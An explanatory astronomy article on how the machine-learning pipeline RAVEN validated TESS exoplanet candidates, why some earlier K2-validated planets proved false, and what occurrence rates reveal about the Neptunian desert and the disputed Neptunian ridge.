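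They estimate that their method would find about 12,000 candidates across the whole sky if it performed equally well everywhere. The T16 search already has nearly that many from a single year of data covering about half the sky. Until astronomers follow up a random sample of T16 candidates, the total is best treated as the number of signals worth checking rather than the number of likely planets.

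Automated classifications also differ from the official candidate list. When Valizadegan and colleagues applied ExoMiner++ to 147,568 unlabelled signals in TESS's two-minute data, it classified 7,330 as planet candidates. These signals came from only 1,987 distinct candidates, because TESS often detects the same object several times. Only 50 of those candidates were new. ExoMiner++ accepted 1,797 (72%) of the 2,506 official candidates that had not yet been confirmed or rejected.

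It's harder to say how much these lists overlap with RAVEN's. Roth and colleagues compared their candidates with the official and community lists as they stood in January 2026, two months before the Warwick announcement. Some of their new candidates may therefore also be in the RAVEN catalogue. The three searches also define their targets differently, so a planet may be missing from one list because that search didn't include its star.

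### What the AI contributed

RAVEN found the dips with a box search, which uses no machine learning and follows the same basic method astronomers have used since 2002. If the estimate of 4.8 million peaks is about right, the later steps kept about one in 2,400. The classifiers and the checks on depth and signal strength removed most of the others.

Cui and colleagues report how the classifiers performed on simulated signals held back from training. In every comparison, more than 99% of the signals the classifiers accepted as planets were planets. The classifiers found more than 85% of the planets in six of the eight comparisons, but only 80% when the alternative was a planet orbiting a companion star and 78% when it was a planet orbiting a neighbouring star. Tests on simulated signals don't show how accurate the final catalogue is.

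Long lists of signals can also be reduced without machine learning. LEO-Vetter's fixed tests removed more than 99% of the signals in the faint-star search, and TRICERATOPS calculates probabilities without any training. RAVEN's advantage is that it combines these tasks in a process that is fast enough for a survey and treats every signal the same way.

RAVEN also leaves much less for people to do. The T16 team had to inspect about 50,000 signals, and fewer than a third passed that inspection and the check against binary catalogues. In the RAVEN companion study, people removed only 60 of 1,361 signals (4%). They were looking only for wrong periods, so the 4% isn't an error rate.

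Automation makes it easier to measure how many planets a search misses. Cui and colleagues could put simulated planets through the same detection and classification steps as the real signals and count how many passed. To test the T16 search the same way, people would have to inspect thousands of simulated signals as well as the real ones.

The team validated 118 planets with the help of AI. Astronomers designed the survey and made the final decisions, so "AI confirmed 118 planets" gives the software too much credit.

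## What later observations showed about validated planets

The best check on a calculated false-positive probability is to observe the star again with a method that doesn't rely on the same inputs. RAVEN's 118 planets are too recent for many such checks, but astronomers have rechecked some of an older, comparable list. *197 Candidates and 104 Validated Planets in K2's First Five Fields* (Crossfield, Ciardi and colleagues, 2016) reports 104 planets validated with vespa in data from K2, the Kepler telescope's second mission. By the end of 2017, two teams had shown that six of the 104 were not planets.

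### What each kind of observation can rule out

Even rough radial-velocity measurements can reveal a companion star. Crossfield and colleagues found that the star EPIC 205148699 moved back and forth at up to 28 kilometres per second in step with its dips, so a second star was causing them. Another star's velocity varied by 50 metres per second, but not at the period of the dips, so the team did not treat it as a false positive. Measurements of K2-44 did not detect its companion's pull, but they limited the companion's mass to less than 12 times the Earth's, which rules out a star.

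A lack of detected motion in the target star doesn't rule out every binary. A faint pair of stars blended with the target can cause the dips, while the bright star that supplies most of the light in the spectrum may hardly move. Mayo and colleagues (2018), in *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars*, therefore used small velocity changes to rule out only binaries that included the target. To confirm a planet, astronomers need to detect a small motion whose period and timing match the dips.

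Even a single spectrum can reveal a blend, because a second star adds its own lines. Crossfield and colleagues could detect stars within 0.4 arcseconds of the target if they were at least 1% as bright. The method fails if the two stars' velocities differ by less than about 10 kilometres per second, because their lines then overlap. Companions in wide orbits often have velocities this similar.

Sharp images can reveal many of those companions. Adaptive optics uses a mirror that changes shape to correct atmospheric blurring, and speckle imaging combines many exposures, each a fraction of a second long. Crossfield and colleagues obtained such images for 164 of their candidate systems. Near K2-13, whose planet another team had already validated, they found a star 3.2 arcseconds away and about 200 times fainter in infrared light. That star was still bright enough to be the source of the dips,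 and the image couldn't show which star was dimming, so they recommended treating the planet as a candidate again.

Ground-based telescopes can separate stars a few arcseconds apart, so astronomers can watch the target and its neighbours at the time of the next predicted dip to see which star dims. If a neighbour dims deeply, that rules out the planet explanation. This works even when the dip on the target would be too shallow to measure from the ground, because an eclipse on a faint neighbour must be much deeper to produce the same signal.

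Follow-up observations can also show that a candidate rated a likely false positive is a real planet. Vespa gave HAT-P-56 b a 65% chance of being a false positive and K2-31 b an 84% chance, but radial velocities had confirmed both as hot Jupiters.

### Three planets that were binaries on neighbouring stars

*Disproval of the validated planets K2-78b, K2-82b, and K2-92b* (Cabrera, Barros and colleagues, 2017) grew out of a search for small, hot planets whose atmospheres could be studied. K2-92 b looked like a good target. The validation paper had reported a radius 2.56 times the Earth's, a 17-hour orbit and a false-positive probability below 0.12%.

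When the team measured the star's light with different apertures, the dip was deepest in the largest one and absent in the smallest. The signal came from a star 15 arcseconds away. The target has a magnitude of 12.1 and the neighbour 17.0, a difference of 4.9. Five magnitudes correspond to a factor of 100 in brightness, so

neighbour's light / target's light = 10^(−0.4 × 4.9) ≈ 1.1%

The neighbour is an eclipsing binary that dims by 35%. If all its light falls in the aperture, the total drops by

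35% × 1.1% ≈ 0.4%

This matches the dip in the largest aperture. The validation paper listed a depth of only 0.03%, which would fit an aperture that caught about a twelfth of the neighbour's light.

Alternate dips also differed in depth, which showed that the true period was 1.4 days, with two unequal eclipses per orbit. The centre of light moved in step with the eclipses too. Another team had already noticed the uneven depths and suggested a variable star, clouds of debris or a comet, but had not found the binary.

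The other two cases were similar. K2-78 b, supposedly 1.4 times the Earth's radius, was a binary star about four magnitudes fainter than the target, with eclipses 10% deep. The supposed host of K2-82 b was a red star with only 0.17 times the Sun's radius, so a 2% dip had seemed to fit a planet of just 2.6 Earth radii. The signal came from a neighbour roughly 60 times brighter, whose light curve had a 2.5% eclipse and a clear second one.

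Crossfield and colleagues had taken sharp images, but these covered only a small area and missed the neighbouring stars. The team had compared apertures for some candidates whose images showed a nearby star. The validation calculation had left out the effect of stars already in catalogues, and Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the design of the method was not at fault.

Two of the authors, David Armstrong of Warwick and Rodrigo Díaz, later worked on RAVEN.

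### Three planets that were small stars

Shporer, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed in *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* that the companions of K2-51, K2-67 and K2-76, which had been validated as planets, are stars. They took 31 velocity measurements of the three host stars as part of their work measuring the masses of giant planets with orbits longer than about ten days. The host stars moved at 12.5, 12.0 and 8.7 kilometres per second, whereas a planet of Jupiter's mass would move K2-76 at only about 0.09 kilometres per second. The companions have 0.146, 0.161 and 0.094 times the Sun's mass.

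For K2-51 and K2-67, the main error was in the size of the host star, which the validation paper underestimated by about 20% in both cases. This made their companions about 20% too small as well. For K2-51, the companion-to-star radius ratio was also too low, which made the companion 30% too small in total. Shporer and colleagues traced the stellar errors to poor brightness measurements with understated uncertainties. The fitted stellar models visibly disagreed with some of the data, so a simple goodness-of-fit check would have revealed the problem.

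K2-67 also has a second eclipse, 560 parts per million deep, which is at least ten times deeper than a planet or brown dwarf would cause. Crossfield and colleagues had searched the whole orbit for a second eclipse but assumed that it would last as long as the transit. Because the companion's orbit is elongated, the eclipse should last 1.7 times as long. Shporer and colleagues detected it at only close to three times the noise, and they found no second eclipse for K2-51 or K2-76. A better search would therefore have helped with at most one of the three.

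K2-76's companion is the hardest case. It has about 99 times Jupiter's mass but only 0.89 times its radius, so its transit looks like a planet's. The validation paper also listed an orbital period twice the true value, which may have affected the validation calculation.

Later work found similar errors in Kepler's original catalogue. In *Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems* (2022), Niraula, Shporer and colleagues recalculated planet sizes using stellar radii based on Gaia's distances. The radius estimates for about 3.5% of the host stars changed by more than a factor of two, mostly upwards, because astronomers had underestimated their distances. The new sizes ruled out Kepler-699 b, Kepler-840 b and Kepler-854 b as planets, and probably Kepler-747 b.

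Morton and colleagues had validated Kepler-854 b with vespa. Its estimated radius later rose from 1.5 to 3.0 times Jupiter's, and the existing light curve also contained evidence that it was not a planet. A heavy companion stretches its star slightly, so the star's brightness rises and falls twice per orbit. This variation rarely exceeds 200 parts per million for a planet, but for Kepler-854 it was about 3,500, which implies a companion of about 102 Jupiter masses.

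### Why a 1% limit let six through

| Listed planet | Reported false-positive probability | What it was | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-78 b | under 0.31% | Binary on a fainter neighbour | Neighbour left out |
| K2-82 b | under 0.059% | Binary on a brighter neighbour | Neighbour left out, second eclipse missed |
| K2-92 b | under 0.12% | Binary on a fainter neighbour | Neighbour left out |
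| K2-51 b | about 0.1% | Star of 0.146 solar masses | Host star's radius too small |
| K2-67 b | about 0.1% | Star of 0.161 solar masses | Host star's radius too small, second eclipse missed |
| K2-76 b | about 0.01% | Star of 0.094 solar masses | Same size as a giant planet, period doubled |

If each of the 104 planets had a 1% chance of being false, about one should have failed, and the chance of six or more failures would be less than one in a thousand. The reported probabilities that the six were false add up to only about 0.007 expected failures, which makes the discrepancy much larger. Six is a minimum, since neither team checked all 104. Both teams chose planets that interested them, so their results can't give the failure rate of the whole list.

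A stricter limit on false-positive probability would not have solved the problem. At least five of the six would also have met the 0.27% limit that *Validation of small Kepler transiting planet candidates* (2017) gives for planets validated with BLENDER.

Three of the errors arose because the calculation left out the true explanation, a binary on a neighbouring star. A wrong input can have the same effect by making the true explanation seem impossible. Mayo and colleagues found an extreme example in EPIC 211418290.01. Using all the available brightness measurements, vespa gave it a false-positive probability below one in a million. Some of those measurements had understated uncertainties, so no binary could fit them. When the team used only measurements from one consistent infrared survey, the probability rose to about 60%.

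A false-positive probability of one in a million doesn't include the chance that the inputs are wrong. For K2, that chance was evidently much larger than the probabilities vespa calculated. RAVEN's probabilities depend on similar inputs, so the same caution applies to them.

Cabrera and colleagues accept that validated planets can still be used to study large populations if the analysis allows for some contamination by false positives. They add that the individual false-positive probabilities may not fully describe that contamination. Six errors among 104 planets would hardly change an overall average, but two errors among ten planets of a rare type would noticeably change the average for that type. For detailed work on a single system, they recommend a radial-velocity measurement or other independent evidence, such as shifts in transit times.

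### Whether RAVEN avoids the same errors

RAVEN deals most directly with neighbouring stars. Its position method would have included a catalogued neighbour like K2-92's. However, the evidence is harder to detect with TESS, because a separation of 15 arcseconds is less than one TESS pixel but almost four Kepler pixels. An eclipse like that of K2-92's neighbour would move the centre of light by about 0.06 arcseconds, or 0.003 of a TESS pixel. If noise hid this shift, RAVEN would have to rely more on its classifiers and priors.

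RAVEN's limit of eight Earth radii would have excluded all three small stars, because they appeared to be at least ten times as wide as the Earth even when their sizes were calculated from the wrong radii for their host stars. Other teams set similar limits after these cases. Mayo and colleagues also chose eight Earth radii, unless velocities ruled out a binary, and *60 Validated Planets from K2 Campaigns 5-8* (2018) set the limit at ten. Crossfield and colleagues' own estimates support a limit in this range, with a false-positive rate of 7 or 8% for candidates smaller than eight Earth radii and 54% for larger ones.

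If a star's radius is underestimated, a companion that is too large could still pass the limit of eight Earth radii. K2-76's companion is about ten times as wide as the Earth. If its star's radius were underestimated by 20%, as for K2-51 and K2-67, the companion would appear almost exactly eight times as wide. Gaia's distances make such errors much less common than they were for Kepler and K2. But RAVEN doesn't require a spectrum of the star, which Mayo and colleagues consider essential for identifying evolved stars that are larger than they seem. They also warned that the TESS star catalogue, which combines measurements from many surveys, could have errors at least as large as K2's.

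RAVEN also searches the whole orbit for a second eclipse, but two of the three small stars had no detectable one. People also check RAVEN's results for wrong periods. RAVEN therefore has a safeguard against each known cause of the six failures, though some of these safeguards are only partial.

### Follow-up of RAVEN's planets

The sharp images of five of the 118 planets are useful evidence, but they can't reveal a planet's mass. It is unclear how many of the others have had follow-up observations since the catalogue appeared, or whether any have been refuted.

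A planet's continued presence on a list of confirmed planets is weak evidence that later observations have supported its validation. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Targets Excluded from the Archive* explains that Kepler-468 b and Kepler-1415 b remain listed as confirmed because no peer-reviewed paper has refuted them, although a Kepler working group classified both as false positives.

Radial-velocity measurements could test whether any of the 118 planets is actually a star orbiting the target. A few spectra of each target, accurate to 0.1 kilometres per second, would be enough, because even the lightest star on a 16-day orbit would move a Sun-like star at about 6 kilometres per second. These spectra would be quick to obtain for bright stars and would test the size limit and the stellar radii, but they would not rule out a blended binary.

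The second stage, measuring the planets' masses, takes much more telescope time. A planet of Neptune's mass on a three-day orbit moves a Sun-like star at about 7.6 metres per second, which good spectrographs can measure if the star is bright and quiet. Many smaller planets would move their stars at about one metre per second or less.

Astronomers would learn most about RAVEN's reliability by re-observing randomly chosen planets rather than the most interesting ones. If 6% of the 118 were false, as in the K2 list, a random sample of 50 would have at least about a 95% chance of including a false planet. Proving that RAVEN meets its 1% standard is much harder, because even if all 118 planets proved real, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.5%.

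### What Plato could test

Plato is a European Space Agency telescope that will look for transits of Earth-sized planets around Sun-like stars. ESA's *Plato's electronics ready for space* (2026) reports that the spacecraft has passed its last major test and that its launch is planned for March 2027. Plato has 26 cameras, most of which will work in groups that observe the same stars to reduce noise.

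Unlike TESS, Plato will observe one area of the sky for at least its first two years. A planet on a 16-day orbit would transit about 45 times in those two years, compared with once or twice in a single TESS sector. According to *The PLATO field selection process. II. Characterization of LOPS2* (2025), this nearly continuous coverage should determine the periods of candidates that TESS observed too briefly. It would also make faint second eclipses and small differences between alternate dips easier to detect.

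Plato's first field covers about 5% of the sky (Eschen, Bayliss and colleagues, 2024, *Viewing the PLATO LOPS2 Field Through the Lenses of TESS*). If RAVEN's 118 validated planets were spread evenly across the sky, about six would lie in it. The number could be higher because the field overlaps the region that TESS has observed longest. In August 2024, the field contained 824 official TESS candidates, about 11% of the total. At that rate, it would contain about 13 of RAVEN's validated planets and more than 200 of its 2,000 candidates, though Plato may not observe all of their stars.

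Eschen and colleagues calculate that Plato will be much more sensitive than TESS to planets between one and four times Earth's radius. TESS should already have found nearly all the transiting giants with periods up to about 30 days around bright stars in Plato's field. Plato is therefore best suited to checking the smaller planets, which are also the ones eligible for validation with RAVEN.

Blending will still be a problem for Plato, whose 15-arcsecond pixels each cover about half the area of a TESS pixel. Plato's field reaches the crowded plane of the Milky Way, and *Statistical Properties of Predicted Blended Eclipsing Binary False Positives in PLATO LOPS* (2025) notes that denser fields produce more blended binaries.

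Cabrera and colleagues had suggested that TESS and Plato compare apertures of different sizes. Gutiérrez-Canales, Samadi and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of that idea on simulated data in *Detecting false positives with PLATO using double-aperture photometry and centroid shifts*. An enlarged aperture around the target identified 73% of the binaries that could imitate a planet. A small second aperture centred on the neighbouring star most likely to cause a false positive identified 92%, compared with 84% for the usual method of measuring the centre of light. The second aperture also needs half the computing power and data transmission of the usual method, which matters because Plato will produce over 100 terabits of raw data a day and can send only 0.435 terabits to Earth.

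About 57% of the stars in the simulation had at least one neighbour that could cause a false positive. The team assumed that every neighbour was an eclipsing binary, so this figure does not predict how often false positives will occur.

Plato will also depend on validation because its largest sample will include at least 245,000 stars, far too many for radial-velocity measurements, and most of them are too faint. Astronomers plan to measure masses mainly for planets around a much smaller group of bright stars. They could then test RAVEN again by running it on the TESS data for those stars and comparing its probabilities with the measured masses.

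## How common close-in planets are

Astronomers can also check the RAVEN survey without further observations by comparing its planet frequencies with those from Kepler, a different telescope that watched different stars. The two should be about the same if most of RAVEN's candidates are real and the team has correctly measured how many planets the search missed.

### From a list of planets to a rate

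An occurrence rate is the average number of planets of a given kind per star. A transit survey misses most planets, so each planet it finds has to stand for others like it:

occurrence rate = (1 / number of stars searched) × sum over detected planets of 1 / (chance of transit × chance of detection)

A planet on a three-day orbit around a Sun-like star has about an 11% chance of transiting. If the search detects half of those that transit, it finds between 5 and 6% of all such planets, so each detection represents 17 or 18 planets. Ten detections among 100,000 stars would imply about 176 planets, or 0.18 per 100 stars. On a 16-day orbit, the chance of a transit is less than 4%, so each detection would represent about 54 planets even if the search still detected half of those that transit.

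A planet's chance of transiting follows from geometry, but the chance that a survey will detect the transit is much harder to know. Howard, Marcy and colleagues (2011), in *Planet Occurrence within 0.25 AU of Solar-Type Stars from Kepler*, largely avoided this problem by counting, for each planet size and period, only the stars quiet enough for such a transit to stand out at ten times the noise in 90 days of data. Kepler's software should miss almost no transits that strong. The smaller sample increased the random error, but they preferred that to a systematic error they couldn't measure.

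### Measuring what the search missed

Cui and colleagues kept all of their 2.1 million stars and used simulated planets to measure how many real ones they had missed. They spread these planets evenly over the logarithms of period and radius, up to 20 Earth radii. A simulated planet counted as found only if it passed every stage of the survey:

1. It transits its star and dims it by at least 300 parts per million.
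2. The box search finds it, with a period within 2% of the true one, a transit time within half a day and a depth within a factor of three.
3. It passes the same 90% limits and signal-to-noise limit as the real candidates.

The share that passes all three stages is the completeness for that size and period. It replaces both chances in the formula.

This method also corrects for biases in the classifiers. For example, RAVEN tends to reject planets larger than 16 Earth radii, but it rejects simulated ones too, so the measured completeness is low and each real planet that passes gets more weight. The correction works only if the simulated planets resemble real ones. The simulations put one transiting planet around each star. If RAVEN misses a larger share of planets in systems with several transiting planets, the true completeness is lower than measured, and the published rates are too low.

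Completeness has its own uncertainty. If 30 of 100 simulated planets pass, completeness is about 30%, give or take 5 percentage points. If only 3 of 10 pass, the uncertainty rises to about 13 points. Cui and colleagues included this uncertainty in their final ranges.

The simple formula also fails where a survey finds nothing, because it gives a rate of exactly zero. The team therefore used a statistical model that calculates how likely the observed number of detections would be at each possible rate. Suppose a search of two million stars has a completeness of 2.5% for some kind of planet and finds none. At a rate of 0.006 planets per 100 stars, the search would find three on average and none only 5% of the time, so higher rates are unlikely. A large survey can therefore measure how empty the Neptunian desert is even where it finds no planets.

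### How false positives distort the rate

The correction for missed planets also multiplies any false positives in the catalogue, which distorts the results most where real planets are rare. Magliano, Covone and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the conundrum of the sub-Jovian and Neptune desert*, cite their own earlier vetting, which put the share of false positives at about 75% for TESS candidates in the desert and 34% for those outside it. Counting all these candidates as planets would overestimate the planet occurrence rate by a factor of 4 in the desert and 1.5 elsewhere, making the desert look 2.6 times as full relative to its surroundings as it really is.

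Cui and colleagues weighted each candidate by its lowest RAVEN probability, so a candidate at 92% counted as 0.92 of a planet. Every candidate had passed the 90% limits, so this weighting can lower the rate by at most a tenth. It could also overcount planets, because a candidate with exactly 90% in all seven comparisons would have an overall probability of about 56% but still count as 0.9 of a planet.

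The team recalculated the rates with 18 combinations of classifiers, probability limits and signal-to-noise limits to test how much such choices matter. Stricter limits leave fewer candidates but also lower the completeness, so the rates should stay the same. They did in most ranges of size and period, but in four ranges, all at the edges of the survey, they varied by more than their typical uncertainty. In one of these, the rate fell when the team raised the probability limit to 99%. The team says this happened because too few simulated planets passed to estimate completeness well, but false positives among the candidates at the 90% limit would have had the same effect.

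### The rates from the RAVEN sample

| Planets | Radius (Earth radii) | Period | Planets per 100 stars | 68% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All close-in planets | 2–20 | 0.5–16 days | 9.4 | 8.8–10.1 |
| Hot Jupiters | 8–20 | 0.8–10 days | 0.39 | 0.37–0.42 |
| Planets in the Neptunian desert | depends on period | up to a few days | 0.08 | 0.07–0.09 |

These rates are for F, G and K stars. The first figure counts planets, and some stars have several, so fewer than 9.4% of stars have a close-in planet. In the Kepler sample that Howard and colleagues used, about a quarter of the stars with a planet of 2 to 2.8 Earth radii had a second known planet.

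Multiplying each rate by the number of stars shows how much of the rate comes from the correction. The 432 hot-Jupiter candidates represent about 8,200 planets, or 19 each, close to the worked example above. The other 869 candidates represent about 189,000, or more than 200 each. Most of these are planets of two to four Earth radii, often called sub-Neptunes, whose shallow transits the survey usually misses. The hot-Jupiter rate is therefore much less sensitive to errors in completeness than the overall rate.

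In October 2026, Cui and colleagues reported 12.1 close-in planets per 100 F stars (9.8 to 15.1), 10.2 per 100 G stars (9.2 to 11.4) and 13.1 per 100 K stars (11.9 to 14.5). The average, weighted by the number of stars of each type, is about 11.4, a fifth higher than the 9.4 in their January paper. Both papers use the same stars and candidates, so the difference comes from the analysis. For the October paper, the researchers recalculated the completeness for each type of star and left out ranges without detections. The overall rate is probably more uncertain than the published range indicates.

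Hot Jupiters seem to be more common around cooler stars, with 0.30 per 100 F stars, 0.50 per 100 G stars and 0.67 per 100 K stars. The difference between F and K stars is more than four times its uncertainty. But the K stars in the sample are mostly the hottest of their type, because cooler ones are faint and the survey includes only those nearby. The F stars are farther away on average and may contain fewer heavy elements, which would also make giant planets rarer around them.

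The January paper reports a higher overall rate for stars within 326 light-years, at 15.4 planets per 100 stars (13.9 to 17.0). The team attributes this to a larger share of K stars, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even the later rate for K stars is only 13.1. The nearby sample is also small, so a few detections at the shortest periods can raise its rate noticeably.

### Comparison with Kepler

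For a fair comparison, both surveys have to cover the same sizes and periods. The January paper used two published analyses of Kepler data, one by Hsu and colleagues from 2019 and the other by Kunimoto and Matthews from 2020:

| Planets compared | Kepler, per 100 stars | TESS, per 100 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 2–16 Earth radii, 0.5–16 days (Hsu) | 11.4 (10.3–12.6) | 9.2 (8.6–9.9) |
| 2–16 Earth radii, 0.75–12.5 days (Kunimoto and Matthews) | 6.7 | 7.2 (6.7–7.7) |
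| Neptunian desert (from Hsu's rates) | below 0.69 | 0.08 (0.07–0.09) |

The TESS rate is lower than one Kepler result and higher than the other, and neither difference exceeds 1.5 times the combined uncertainty. The hot-Jupiter rates also agree, at 0.39 per 100 stars from TESS and between 0.4 and 0.57 from Kepler studies. Within small ranges of planet size and period, Cui and colleagues' uncertainties were on average about a tenth of those in Hsu's analysis.

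The largest disagreements are in the desert, where some TESS rates are about 30 times lower than those of Kunimoto and Matthews. Kepler detected no planets in those parts of the desert, so Kunimoto and Matthews's rates there mostly reflect their statistical assumptions. TESS has searched about ten times as many stars as Kepler and can set much tighter upper limits on the rates.

This agreement is evidence that false positives do not dominate the RAVEN candidates. If half of the measured rate came from false positives, the true TESS rate would be about 4.6, less than half of Hsu's figure. But the rates could also agree because two errors offset each other, such as accepting too many false positives and overestimating the survey's completeness. The comparison tests the candidates selected with the 90% limits as a group, so it can't identify false planets among the 118.

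In their October paper, Cui and colleagues emphasize that the TESS and Kepler surveys used different telescopes, software, star catalogues and statistics. However, their results are not fully independent of Kepler's, because RAVEN's priors and most of its training planets follow Kepler's occurrence rates. The best answer to this concern is the second set of classifiers, which was trained on evenly spread planets and gave similar rates except where too few simulated planets survived to measure completeness.

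### A region with few Neptunes

On a plot of radius against period, the Neptunian desert is roughly a triangle, widest at the shortest periods and narrowing to a point at a few days. Small rocky planets lie below it and hot Jupiters above it. Detection bias can't explain the gap, because a Neptune-sized planet on a two-day orbit is easier to detect than a smaller planet on the same orbit or a similar planet farther out.

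False positives long obscured the desert's outline. Owen and Lai (2018), in *Photoevaporation and High-Eccentricity Migration Created the Sub-Jovian Desert*, note that the desert looked very clean once Morton and colleagues had removed many false positives from the Kepler catalogue. A few small, rocky planets also appear in the desert by mistake. They are so hot that their surfaces are vaporizing, and the dust they trail blocks extra light, which makes them look much larger.

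In 2024, a search by Melton and colleagues reported hundreds of new TESS candidates in the desert. Magliano and colleagues point out that if a large fraction of these were real, the desert would be far less empty than it appeared in Kepler data. The RAVEN rate of 0.08 desert planets per 100 stars, or about one for every 1,250 stars, is evidence against this. Hot Jupiters are about five times as common.

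The October paper measured the desert's edges from corrected occurrence rates rather than from a plot of known planets. For planets larger than about 11 Earth radii, the edge is at a period of 2.2 days. For smaller planets it moves to longer periods, reaching about 6 days at 8 Earth radii. The density of planets falls across the upper edge into the desert, by a factor of about 190 around F stars but only 20 around K stars. The desert contains 0.07 planets per 100 F stars, 0.09 per 100 G stars and 0.15 per 100 K stars, although the difference between F and K stars is only 1.6 times its uncertainty.

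### What could have emptied the desert

Owen and Lai argue that different processes made the two edges. At the lower edge, small planets lose their atmospheres. X-rays and ultraviolet light from the star heat the upper atmosphere to 5,000–10,000 K, and the gas escapes. Stars emit strongly at these wavelengths for only about their first 100 million years, so a planet keeps its atmosphere if losing it would take longer than that. Planets closer to the star receive more radiation and can keep only thinner atmospheres, so the largest surviving planets are smaller at shorter periods. The calculations match the observed edge if the planets' solid cores have a maximum mass slightly above ten times the Earth's.

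Radiation alone can't explain the upper edge, because giant planets hold on to their gas too well. The edge begins at about 0.1 Jupiter masses and a period of three days. If radiation had set it, the smallest mass that could survive would increase only slowly towards the star:

minimum mass ∝ period^(−2/3)

At a period of one day, it would still be only about 0.2 Jupiter masses. Planets slightly heavier than this should then be common on one-day orbits, but astronomers find almost none.

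Owen and Lai propose that giant planets formed far out and arrived later on very elongated orbits, after another planet or a companion star had disturbed them. At each close approach, the star's gravity stretches the planet. This tidal force gradually shrinks the orbit and makes it circular, but a planet that comes too close is torn apart. The closest safe distance is roughly

2.7 × (star mass / planet mass)^(1/3) × planet radius

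An elongated orbit ends up as a circle with a radius of about twice its closest approach to the star. The shortest possible final period is therefore about 1.5 days for a planet with Jupiter's mass and radius orbiting the Sun, and about 2.8 days for one of the same size with 0.3 times the mass. Lighter giants have to stop farther out, which gives the upper edge its slope.

Some planets heavier than Jupiter orbit inside this limit. Owen and Lai's explanation is that tides raised on the star later pull these planets slowly inwards. Only WASP-52 b was clearly inconsistent with their model. But they had fitted the strength of the star's tides to the observed planets, so the good match at high masses is not an independent test.

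The October paper provides a new test. The star's mass cancels out of the formula for the shortest safe period, so a tidal edge should be at the same period around all types of star. The nearly vertical part of the edge is at similar periods for F stars (2.2 days) and K stars (2.1 days). The result for G stars, 1.2 days, is lower but very uncertain. However, the outer end of the slope seems to move, from 8.6 days for F stars to 4.8 for G and 4.1 for K. Cui and colleagues suggest that radiation from hotter stars later removed gas from planets that had survived migration. The shift from F to K is only 1.8 times its uncertainty, and they have not yet calculated whether radiation could cause it.

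In 2025, Shreyas Vissapragada and Aida Behmard reported that the few planets inside the desert tend to orbit stars rich in heavy elements, like the stars that have giant planets and unlike those that have only small ones. Lauren Doyle and colleagues found the same pattern that year, and also found that planets with periods shorter than 3.5 days are much denser than those farther out. The closer planets seem to have almost no gas, whereas gas makes up an estimated 20 to 40% of the mass of the others. TOI-1853 b is an extreme case, with 73 times the Earth's mass and nearly twice its density.

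These planets may be the cores of former giants that lost their gas. Radiation can't strip a giant completely, according to Owen and Lai, so this would probably require tides, either during migration or later as the planet spirals inwards. The planets may instead have formed when several smaller ones collided and lost their lighter material. Vissapragada and Behmard consider this less likely because stars with only small planets contain fewer heavy elements. In the October rates, the desert has only 2 to 8% as many planets larger than eight Earth radii as the hot-Jupiter population. This would fit if a small minority of hot Jupiters were losing their gas, but the low number alone isn't enough to establish where the planets came from.

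### The dispute over the Neptunian ridge

In *Mapping the exo-Neptunian landscape* (2024), Amadeo Castro-González and colleagues reported that planets of 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii in Kepler data seemed to concentrate at periods between 3.2 and 5.7 days. They called this concentration the Neptunian ridge and located it between the desert and a moderately populated "savanna" at longer periods. The excess over the savanna was 3.5 times its uncertainty. Co-author David Armstrong of the Warwick group has since argued against the ridge.

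If the ridge is real, it may be where migrating planets settled after narrowly escaping destruction. Castro-González (2026) cites other evidence for this in *The Neptunian ridge through the lens of TESS*. Ridge planets are denser than savanna planets and seldom have close neighbours, and several have tilted or elongated orbits.

In their October paper, Cui and colleagues concluded that the TESS rates do not require a ridge, because a curve that rises and then levels off fits them almost as well as one with an added bump. Castro-González reanalysed the rates that the Warwick team had released in January and reached the opposite conclusion. He found about twice as many planets per day of orbital period in the ridge (2.83 to 5.66 days) as in the savanna (5.66 to 11.31 days), and put the probability of an excess at 99.9%.

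Cui and Armstrong (2026), in *The Neptunian ridge depends on the choice of linear or logarithmic period*, replied that dividing the number of planets by the interval's width in days creates this excess. If both intervals contained ten planets, the ridge interval, which is 2.83 days wide, would have 3.5 planets per day, and the savanna interval, which is 5.65 days wide, would have 1.8. The ridge would look twice as dense with the same number of planets.

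Most studies of occurrence rates use the logarithm of the period instead, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. Both intervals span a factor of two, so they have the same width on this scale. For planets of 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii, Cui and Armstrong found the ridge to be 0.91 times as dense as the savanna, with a range of 0.75 to 1.12. They also simulated planets spread evenly on the logarithmic scale and removed 99% of those in the desert. The simulation had no added ridge, but the ridge interval was still 2.14 times as dense as the savanna when measured per day, almost the same as the 2.16 that Castro-González had derived from the 2024 study.

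The two sides agree on the data. In the rates that Castro-González used, the ridge interval contains about 1.07 times as many planets as the savanna interval. Whether this is an excess depends on how many planets one would expect without a ridge. Expecting an equal number of planets per day would be odd, because it would put twice as many planets in the savanna interval as in the ridge interval. Cui and Armstrong argue that the logarithmic scale is the natural one because tides, radiation and orbital distance all depend on powers of the period. Their argument is convincing, and the twofold excess is not good evidence for a separate group of planets.

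A smaller ridge is still possible. Castro-González found a 2.3-fold excess per day for hot Jupiters, whose concentration near three days is well established. On the logarithmic scale, that excess is only about 16%, barely more than its uncertainty. Comparing two such wide intervals could therefore miss a real concentration. The distribution also differs between planet sizes, regardless of the scale. The savanna interval contains more than three times as many sub-Neptunes as the ridge interval, but about the same number of Neptune-sized planets.

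The evidence from densities, neighbours and orbits also remains, because it comes from comparing the properties of planets in the two regions rather than their numbers. Cui and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a true ridge from a plateau would take about four times as many candidates of this size. More TESS data and the Plato mission could supply them.
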